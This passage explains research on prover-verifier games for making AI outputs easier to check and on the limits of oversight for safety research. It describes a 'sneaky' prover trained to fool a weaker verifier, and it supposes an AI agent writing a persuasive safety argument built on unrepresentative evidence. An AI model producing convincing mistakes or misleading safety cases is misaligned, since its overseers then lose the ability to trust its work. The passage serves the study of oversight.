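Another proposal is to keep asking for answers but train models to make them easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. (Jan Hendrik Kirchner is also an author of the August study.) They repeated three kinds of training:

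- A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
- A larger "helpful" prover earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
- A "sneaky" prover earns rewards for wrong solutions that fool the verifier, which provide harder examples for its next round of training.

The helpful prover became more accurate over time, and the verifier became harder to fool. People with little time to check the solutions also became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's work, although the training had used only a small model as the checker. By contrast, training a model for correct answers alone had made its solutions harder to follow. However, the helpful prover improved less than a model trained only to be correct.

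People became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on, which shows that optimising a model against a checker can also produce more convincing mistakes. A developer would release only the helpful prover, but the benefit still depends on rewarding the right one. That is easy in school mathematics, because there is an answer key. Lewis Hammond and Sam Adam-Day later placed such games in a general framework in which a verifier can question one or more provers. They tested it on checking computer code, where researchers could also establish independently which answers were right.

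Safety research often has no answer key to check findings against. An AI agent could write a clear argument that a new model is safe, and a weaker checker could follow every step without noticing that the evidence came from an unrepresentative test. Bowkis and colleagues see some promise in breaking hard judgements into easier ones, but point out that experts will still disagree about some of the parts. Somebody would also have to combine the answers, and existing methods don't account for reassuring answers that all depend on the same doubtful assumption.
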